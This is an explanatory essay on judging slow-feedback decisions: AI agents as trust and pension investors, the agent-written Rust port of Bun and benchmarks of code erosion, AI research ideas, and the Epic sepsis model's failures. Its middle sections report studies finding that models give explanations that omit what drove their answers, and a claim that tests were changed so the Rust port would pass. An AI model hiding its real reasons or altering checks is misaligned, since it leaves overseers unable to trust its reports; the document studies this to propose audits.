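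Suppose stocks fall by 30% and everything else holds its value. If the agent has kept 50% of the trust in stocks, the trust loses $300,000. The trustee is probably not liable, because 50% was a reasonable choice and she carried out her reviews.

Suppose instead that the software failed to enforce the limit, the agent held 75% in stocks for six months, and the trustee skipped her reviews. The trust loses $450,000, compared with $360,000 at the 60% maximum. The trustee and the firm could be liable for about $90,000, the part of the loss caused by breaking the terms. If stocks had risen by 30%, the breach would have been just as serious and the trustee just as imprudent, but the beneficiary would have had no loss to recover.

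### Prudence in pension plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) sets the rules for most private-sector pension plans in the US. It covers about 837,000 retirement plans with more than $12 trillion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026). The people who control these plans, called fiduciaries, must act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters. A fiduciary who does not understand investments can therefore fail this standard despite good intentions.

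Under a 1979 regulation, fiduciaries can meet this standard when they choose an investment by giving "appropriate consideration" to the relevant facts, including the risk of loss and the possible gain compared with similar alternatives, and then acting accordingly. Courts judge a fiduciary's decision as of the date it was made. In *DiFelice v. U.S. Airways* (2007), a federal appeals court said that prudence "cannot be measured in hindsight". More recently, in *Johnson v. Quest Diagnostics*, another appeals court ruled for an employer whose funds had allegedly performed poorly. Goodwin's *ERISA Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the court held that poor performance was not enough to justify a trial when the fiduciaries had a sound process for monitoring the funds.

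ERISA is stricter than the trust act about who can be the agent. To shift responsibility for managing a plan's assets to an investment manager, the plan must appoint a registered adviser, bank or insurer that acknowledges in writing that it is a fiduciary. An AI system can't meet that requirement, though a firm that uses one can.

### The 2026 proposal and its six factors

In March 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) proposed a regulation on how fiduciaries choose the funds that a retirement plan offers to employees. President Trump had ordered the department to make it easier for plans to include assets such as private equity and cryptocurrency. The proposal applies to every kind of fund, so it would also cover one run by an AI. It lists six factors for a fiduciary to consider, and most of them would raise particular problems for such a fund:

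| Factor | What the fiduciary must establish | Problem with an AI-run fund |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The expected return after fees is good for the level of risk, over a suitable period and compared with similar funds | The current model may have only months of live results |
| Fees | The fees are reasonable for the return and services, though they need not be the lowest | A higher fee for skill requires evidence of skill |
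| Liquidity | The plan and its members can get cash when they need it | Few problems if the fund holds listed shares |
| Valuation | The fund can be valued accurately and on time | The agent should not value its own unlisted holdings |
| Benchmark | A comparison exists with similar objectives, strategy and risks | The strategy may change with the model |
| Complexity | The fiduciary understands the fund or gets expert help | Experts may not know why the model made a trade |

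The proposal presumes that a fiduciary's conclusion about a factor is reasonable if the fiduciary considered the factor "objectively, thoroughly, and analytically," and it calls for courts to give that conclusion significant deference. This would add to fiduciaries' existing advantage, since people who sue them already have to prove that the process was bad. Courts would not have to follow the regulation, but the department expects them to find it persuasive.

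The proposal includes examples of good and bad processes. In one, a fiduciary compares the returns of three fund series over one, three, five and ten years and relies mostly on the ten-year figures. If a fund replaced its AI model every year, its ten-year figures would describe ten different managers. In another example, a fiduciary picks a version of a fund without noticing that an identical version costs less. Anyone could identify that mistake on the day of the decision, without waiting for returns.

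The proposal does not cover monitoring a fund after it has been chosen, although the department expects to issue guidance on this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the department generally thinks the same factors should apply to monitoring a fund as to choosing one. Monitoring an AI-run fund is more important than choosing it, because the firm may soon replace the model.

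The Labor Department argues that employers avoid useful investments because lawsuits are expensive even when they fail. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, say the rule would endanger people's savings. On November 10, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not given employers specific guidance on basics such as how to value private equity, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* (2026).

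The White House received the final rule for review on 5 November 2026. *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), a report from the hedge fund site HedgeCo, said four days later that the text was still unpublished, so the six factors and the presumption could have changed.

### When poor returns suggest a poor process

Employees who suspect that a fund was badly chosen usually can't see how the fiduciaries chose it. They can get the internal records only if their lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, so they often have to start with the fund's return. In *Anderson v. Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee*, the Supreme Court is considering when that is enough for a lawsuit to proceed.

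After the 2008 financial crisis, Intel added hedge funds and private equity to its retirement funds to reduce the risk of large losses. Winston Anderson, a former employee, sued in 2019, arguing that this was imprudent and that the funds had earned less than ordinary investments. The lower courts dismissed the case because he had not offered a "meaningful benchmark", that is, a comparable investment that had done better. He had compared Intel's funds with funds that held more stocks, but those funds had a different goal.

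For example, suppose a fund aims to limit losses by keeping half its money in stocks and half in assets that return 4%. In a year when stocks return 20%, the fund should return 12%. If it returns 10%, it trails the stock market by ten percentage points, but eight of those points come from its lower-risk goal. Only the other two could suggest a poor process, though they could also be bad luck.

Most appeals courts that have considered the question require a benchmark when a claim relies on poor returns. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Johnson v. Parker-Hannifin*, holding that a benchmark can help but is not essential, because other facts may suggest a bad process. The Ninth Circuit, which ruled for Intel, partly agrees with the Sixth, because it accepted that someone can sue over a bad process without a benchmark if they do not rely on performance.

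The Supreme Court heard the case on 6 October 2026. Anderson's lawyer argued that the Ninth Circuit had effectively demanded an identical fund as a comparison, but Justice Kagan called this a "caricature" of the ruling. The lawyer conceded that performance claims need some comparison, and Intel's lawyer agreed that the funds need not be identical. The federal government supported Intel but proposed an easier test than some courts use, under which the comparison fund need only have the same goals. According to the National Law Review, the justices seemed inclined to require a benchmark and explain what makes one meaningful. Legal 500's *What The Intel 401(k) Lawsuit Means For Workers In Large Plans* (2026) described the case as still undecided on 17 November.

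The government's test would be the best one for AI-run funds. If a benchmark had to use the same strategy, a fund with an unusual model might have no benchmark, and nobody could cite its poor returns as evidence against it. Anderson's side argued that Intel's strategy was too unusual to have a benchmark. The Ninth Circuit replied that this confused the fund's goal with its method. By the same reasoning, employees could compare an AI-run fund for people retiring in 2045 with other funds that have the same goal and a similar level of risk.

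### Documents without a process

The most obvious weakness of a process standard is that people can document a process they did not follow. A committee can choose a fund with little discussion and ask a consultant to write the analysis afterwards. AI makes this easier. A thorough report on six factors used to take an expert days, so the report was some evidence that someone had thought about the decision. A language model can now write one in minutes, even for a bad fund.

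An agent's software can automatically record each document the agent opens and each order it places, with the time. If the agent reports that it compared the fees of eight funds, the trustee can check whether it retrieved all eight fees before it placed the order. As long as the agent can't edit the record, this check can reveal that a reported step never happened, but it can't reveal that the agent retrieved the fees and ignored them.

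The 1979 regulation addresses the second problem by requiring fiduciaries to act in accordance with what they considered. The 2026 proposal replaces that general phrase with the six factors and examples, some of which require the fiduciary to read an adviser's analysis critically before adopting it. Courts should probably apply the same condition to an AI's report. If nobody can show that the fiduciary questioned any of it, the report is poor evidence of prudence.

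### Reasons that did not drive the choice

The problem is harder when the agent did all the work but gives the wrong reason for its choice. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what determined the decision. A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, so a sensible explanation may not be faithful.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows how they reached their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually did not mention it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had worked out the answer from the question.

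Experiments on investing and hiring suggest similar problems, though they were not designed to test explanations. In *Profit Mirage*, most of the trading agents' predictions stayed the same when the news was changed, so an agent that cited the changed news as its reason would probably have given an unfaithful explanation. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the order of the résumés affected the choice, so an explanation that listed only the winner's qualifications would have been incomplete.

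METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a partial reply in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It argued that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but needs to write out its reasoning when a task is difficult. When METR used hints that were hard to exploit, the models' reasoning nearly always revealed that they had used them. This is reassuring about long chains of reasoning, such as a complicated valuation, but less so about a simple preference, such as favouring a well-known company, which a model could act on without mentioning it. The finding also applies only to the reasoning a model writes before it decides, not to a summary written afterwards for the file.

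A trustee can test an agent's stated reason by changing it and running the agent again. Suppose the agent sells a bond fund and says the reason is its 0.9% fee. Because a model's choices can vary from run to run, the trustee reruns the decision 100 times with the real fee and 100 times with a fee of 0.1%. If the agent sells in 92 of the high-fee runs and 90 of the low-fee runs, the fee had little effect on the decision. If it sells in only 30 of the low-fee runs, the fee mattered.

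The firm should also change things the agent did not mention, such as the fund's name or its place in the list. No set of tests can cover every hidden influence, but these take minutes, and the firm can run them before any returns come in. People also give reasons that did not drive their choices, and nobody can rerun the same committee meeting 100 times. An AI agent can therefore be easier to test than the people it replaces, provided the firm keeps the old model and everything the agent saw.

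### A sound process without skill

An agent can follow every step and still have no skill. Suppose the trustee's agent reads the right reports, keeps to its limits and explains its trades honestly, but its choices are no better than chance. If it charges 1% a year more than an index fund, the trust loses about $20,000 a year. Section 8 protects the trustee from being judged in hindsight whether or not the agent has skill.

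Courts accept this risk. In *Taylor v. United Technologies* (2009), a federal court refused to treat actively managed funds as imprudent merely because some evidence showed that index funds generally did better. A rule punishing every fiduciary who chose an unskilled manager would be hard to apply, because courts would rarely know which managers lacked skill.

A good process should at least show how little evidence of skill there is. A trustee who compares costs and alternatives, as she should under both statutes, will see that she is paying $20,000 a year for an unproven advantage. Unless the agent provides something else worth the money, the prudent choice is the index fund. Process standards therefore work better in investing than they might elsewhere, because investors have a cheap alternative that requires no skill. An employer choosing a new hire has no such alternative, and a careful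 record of how its agent ranked the applicants would not show that the ranking was any good.

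## Software designs and research plans that never get a clean result

A software team has no benchmark for a design like the index a trustee can compare her fund with. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for searching source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. Later versions must handle more programming languages, search by the structure of the code, and fix what they find. A developer could write the first version quickly for Python only, or spend longer on a design that makes other languages easy to add. Both designs would pass every test of the first version. The quick design is the better choice if nobody ever asks for a second language, and it creates extra work only if someone does.

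Suppose a software team chooses the quicker of two designs, and two years later every change takes a month. The team still can't be sure it chose badly, because it never built the other design, which might have had its own problems. Its developers have also made hundreds of smaller choices since then, any of which could have caused the delay. The result also depends on how well the engineers worked, so a mediocre design can succeed and a good one can fail. A research plan is just as hard to judge, since a project may fail because of a bad idea or bad experiments.

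Tests can show immediately whether a program works as intended, but developers only learn its *maintainability*, or how easy it is to change, when they change it later.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bought it in December 2025. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, described the project that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Programmers have to manage memory themselves in Zig, and their mistakes had caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to do the translation by hand.

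AI agents rewrote Bun, a JavaScript runtime, in 11 days, turning 535,000 lines of Zig into 780,000 lines of Rust for about $165,000, according to the Czech news report *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* on Root.cz. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tested them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice.

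Bun's tests make about a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms.

This was quick and fairly strong evidence that the Rust version of Bun behaved like the Zig version. The evidence would be weaker if developers had changed some tests to let the Rust version pass, as critics claimed in Techzine's Dutch news report *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Users also reported faults that they said the Zig version did not have.

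A main reason for the port was to make the code easier to maintain, but the tests could not show whether the Rust version would be. Sumner deliberately kept the new code close to the old and planned to improve it later, partly by reducing the amount of "unsafe" code, where Rust's compiler does not enforce all its memory rules. The benefit of the port therefore depends partly on that later work.

Later reports are mixed. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code in July and found a version of Bun that had no stable release yet. Tero Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained that Sumner had repeatedly missed the release dates he announced. Piirainen, who had moved all his development to Bun, also counted more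 than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In one month, an automated account had made 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code), compared with Sumner's 790.

The stable release came on 20 August. Bun (2026) reported that it fixed over 2,900 issues and used up to 35% less memory, but these figures cover all the work since version 1.3, not just the port. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, announced fixes for another 166 issues on 10 October. Developers were still maintaining the code, but a large number of fixes can mean either that bugs are easy to fix or that there are many of them.

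A better measure would be the number of memory faults users report each month before and after the port, since Rust should prevent these faults. Even that would not show for certain whether the port helped, because there is no Zig version for comparison that the same team kept improving with the same agents.

### Other developers changing the code

One way to measure maintainability is to give the code to someone else and ask them to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues did this in *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first task, participants added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first task without using AI.

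AI assistants reduced the median time for the first task by 30.7%. In the second task, developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. This difference was not statistically significant: the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Code quality scores did not differ significantly either.

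The experiment found no sign of harm, but it could have missed a fair amount of it. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people for the second task but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Another 150 developers assigned to that task never submitted a working solution. Many may never have started, but anyone who gave up because the code was confusing is missing from the results.

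The second task was also a single change to a small application, but the problems caused by poor design often become serious only after many changes. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, and got the second-highest quality score in the first task. The score averages quality across files, so it does not capture the extra work of maintaining more code. The experiment took place in late 2024, before developers commonly delegated whole tasks to coding agents.

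Larger studies of real work have mostly measured speed. Borg and colleagues describe three trials with 4,867 developers, in which those with access to GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, completed 26% more tasks a week. The trials measured code quality only roughly and indirectly, by how often the software built successfully.

Studies of code repositories can follow projects for longer. Borg and colleagues summarise a study by He and colleagues (2026), covering 806 GitHub projects, of the effects of adopting Cursor, an AI coding tool. It compared changes in projects after they adopted Cursor with changes in other projects over the same period. Adopters made more commits and added more code, but the code became more complex and automatic checks found more potential problems. He and colleagues concluded that the early gains in speed tend to give way to a growing maintenance burden. This is plausible,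 but a team may adopt Cursor when it is about to write a lot of new code, which would add complexity even without an AI tool.

### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* compresses this process into a few hours. It contains 36 problems divided into 196 steps. An agent writes a first version, then receives new requirements one step at a time and has to extend its own code without seeing the tests. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none passed every step of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of steps, or 28.1% if tests of earlier features did not count. The rates are low partly because the researchers left out problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt.

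They also measured *erosion*, the tendency for a program's logic to pile up in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent routes through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and two 16-line functions with a complexity of 5. Their masses are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200/240, or 83%. If a developer split the large function into four functions with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would fall to zero, even though the program would still do the same thing.

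A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. The researchers compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step or sampled commit | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |

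In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, partly because the agent repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options. The last row of the table is only a rough comparison, because a benchmark step adds a whole feature, while a commit can be any size.

Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid wasteful code lowered its average erosion from 49% to 21%, but also lowered the share of steps it passed from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases, the code still got worse as the agents extended it.

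Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether the open-source projects changed after AI assistants became common. Of 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, 59% were more eroded afterwards, but the typical rise was only 1.4 points. Projects tend to erode with age anyway, so AI may not be the cause. Erosion is also an early measure. Huge functions are probably harder to change, but the researchers did not time any developers changing them.

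*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 pieces of work drawn from the histories of seven real projects. Agents scored over 80% when each piece started from correct code, but the best score was 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. They continued to add new features but kept breaking old ones.

A drop like this does not prove that an agent's earlier code made its later work harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, point out that more steps simply give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80% of the time will complete all four only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. They propose comparing this expected rate with the actual one:

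residual = ln(expected success rate / actual success rate)

If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. The agent is succeeding about a quarter as often as we would expect from its results on the separate repairs. Poor code from earlier repairs could be the reason, or the agent could be losing track of a long history.

Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark called ChainSWE that comes closer to isolating the effect of inherited code. Agents worked through 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. They fixed 58.9% when they started from code in which the chain's earlier bugs had been fixed correctly, but only 36.5% when they started from their own earlier changes. Nearly half of their later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. Earlier changes therefore make later ones harder, although the cause may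 be mistakes as often as poor design. The newest models in *SlopCodeBench* were GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

### Research ideas before and after the work

A laboratory that carries out enough plans from two sources can find out whether one source does better on average than the other, though it can't find out whether a plan it rejected would have worked better. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) made this kind of comparison in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for new ways of prompting language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from researchers.

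Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 experts then reviewed. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew the source of the ideas. Random assignment is important because people might otherwise work harder on their own ideas. Reviewers rated code quality equally for human and AI ideas, although researchers given AI ideas spent about 17% less time on them.

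| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, once finished | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, once finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas finished with lower ratings, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

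The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether a method beat a simpler one, how much computing the method needed, and whether the comparisons were fair. AI proposals also tended to include impractical plans, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge the output. Researchers replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six AI projects and none of the human ones, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

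A proposal's ratings mostly predicted the finished project's ratings only weakly. Among AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to become projects rated less exciting. These ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by 2026 standards, and newer models may propose better ones. The final ratings were opinions of a short paper and did not measure whether the work influenced anyone.

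In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions in two case studies and had the original authors assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, which a computer can check immediately, but failed at the part that needs judgement, and the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own.

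### How far reviewers agree

These studies depend on expert opinion, and experts often disagree. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees separately review the same 166 papers. The committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%, so they agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

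Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, later compared the papers' review scores with their citation counts. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they reported no correlation for accepted papers, but a positive one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range may partly explain the difference. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. A laboratory could therefore use expert reviewers to discard an agent's weakest proposals, but should not expect them to pick the best of those that remain.

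### Records, prototypes and dates to revisit

Many software teams write a *decision record*, a short note of the situation, the decision and its expected consequences. The programmer Michael Nygard popularised the format in 2011 so that later developers would know why a team had made a choice. When an agent makes the choice, the record is more useful if it also includes predictions that someone can check. For example:

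- **Decision:** Keep all customer data in one database.
- **Rejected option:** A separate database for each country, because the company expects to operate in only three.
- **Prediction:** Adding a fourth country will take less than ten working days (80% likely).
- **Revisit:** On 1 June, or as soon as a change takes more than 20 days.

Even if a design never gets a clean result, a team can check each prediction the agent made about it. If an agent makes 40 separate predictions with 80% confidence, about 32 should come true. If only 24 do, the agent is almost certainly overconfident, because an agent whose confidence was accurate would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Predictions are also easier to check than the agent's stated reasons, which may not be what determined its choice. But the predictions cover only the option the team chose. A developer could also meet a ten-day target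 by cutting corners, so the team should record more than one expected consequence.

A team can compare two options more directly by building a small version of each, which takes much less work with agents. Sumner started the Bun port as a week's trial, and Techzine reports that on 5 May he was still suggesting the code might never become part of Bun. For the code-searching program, a team could have agents build both designs and then add support for a second language to each. If that takes an hour with one design and a day with the other, the team has learned something about maintainability before committing to either. It should repeat the test a few times, because agents' work varies, and it should not tell the agents in advance which changes are coming. The value of the comparison depends on how well the team guesses what changes it will need later. *The Tasteful Agent* drew its questions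 from forks where one direction had already turned out better, but a team choosing between prototypes has to produce that evidence itself.

Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out research ideas, so trying one idea cost about $2,700, not counting computing. That is cheap compared with spending three years on the wrong project, but only some ideas can produce a useful result in 100 hours.

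A date to revisit the decision is most useful if it comes before the decision is hard to reverse. The team should also agree in advance on what would change its mind, such as a prototype failing to beat the simplest existing method by March. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to continue.

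## Clinical models whose failures were found after deployment

In 2021, a study at one health system found that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The model had been released about three years earlier, and hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. Its predictions should have been easy to check, because a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient has developed sepsis.

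### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of people who die in US hospitals have it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis can look like many other illnesses. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018 to warn staff sooner.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, including whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. About every 15 minutes, it produced a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. It was much less independent than an agent because a doctor or nurse still decided what to do.

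Epic built its sepsis prediction model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021, 170 customers used it, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### The 2021 check at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system with whether they developed sepsis. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which is closer to guessing (0.5) than to the top of Epic's reported range.

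Michigan's alerts went off at a score of 6. The counts that Wong, Otles and colleagues reported imply this breakdown:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have needed to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

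Most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught had received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183, one for every 38 stays with an alert, had not. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the model found 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. But the 7% is those 183 patients as a share of all patients with sepsis, so it measures how much the alerts could have added, not the share of missed patients they found.

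Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It said that an alert threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would spare doctors and nurses some false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

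The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the alert threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital chooses. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently, as researcher Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. His team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies. Epic's published reply discussed thresholds and tuning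 but didn't address this criticism.

### Why accuracy varied between hospitals

A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill.

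The AUROC depends on how different patients with sepsis look from everyone else, so a higher rate of sepsis does not lower it by itself. A hospital that sees many people with sprained ankles has more easy comparisons than a cancer centre, because almost any model would give those people lower scores than patients with sepsis.

A model's performance can also vary between groups of patients within a single health system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US. Its AUROC was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, so a large part of the 0.89 comes from distinguishing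 very ill people from those well enough to leave.

### Predicting the doctor instead of the disease

Suppose a nurse notices at 9:00 that a patient is feverish and confused, and a doctor orders antibiotics at 9:30. The sepsis model's score jumps at 9:45, because antibiotics are one of its inputs, and at 10:30 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who checks only whether the score rose before 10:30 will count this as a success with 45 minutes' warning. But the doctor learned nothing from the alert, because the score rose in response to the antibiotics the doctor had ordered on suspicion of infection.

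Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for the first version. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The researchers scored the model three times, each time using only predictions made before a certain point:

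| Predictions used | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model and the same patients. The model looks better than Epic claimed when all its predictions are counted, but is no better than guessing when those made after clinicians had acted are excluded. The middle row is close to the 0.63 from the 2021 study, which means that even that low figure partly reflected suspicions clinicians already had.

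This problem is a form of *label leakage*, where a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is supposed to predict. Leakage explains only part of the drop, because a model also has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. When they removed the later predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So perhaps 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop came from having less information early in the stay, and the rest from relying on what doctors did.

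Another study, of data from 2019 and 2020, also concluded that the first version of Epic's sepsis model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised and acted on it, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

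Epic trained the new version to predict *Sepsis-3*, a research definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time a doctor suspects an infection. Researchers usually infer that suspicion from orders for both a culture and antibiotics in the patient's records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, including hospital stays and emergency department visits. All four had retrained the model on their own data. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each one's alert at the score that caught 60% of cases.

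| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early to score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

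The new version improved on the first, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 when run in the background on the same visits. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers removed predictions made after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

The last row makes the results less impressive. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching 42% of all cases.

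The same score also means different things at different hospitals. A hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 when it needed a threshold of 14, as Michigan did, would miss many more cases than it expected. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital validate the model itself.

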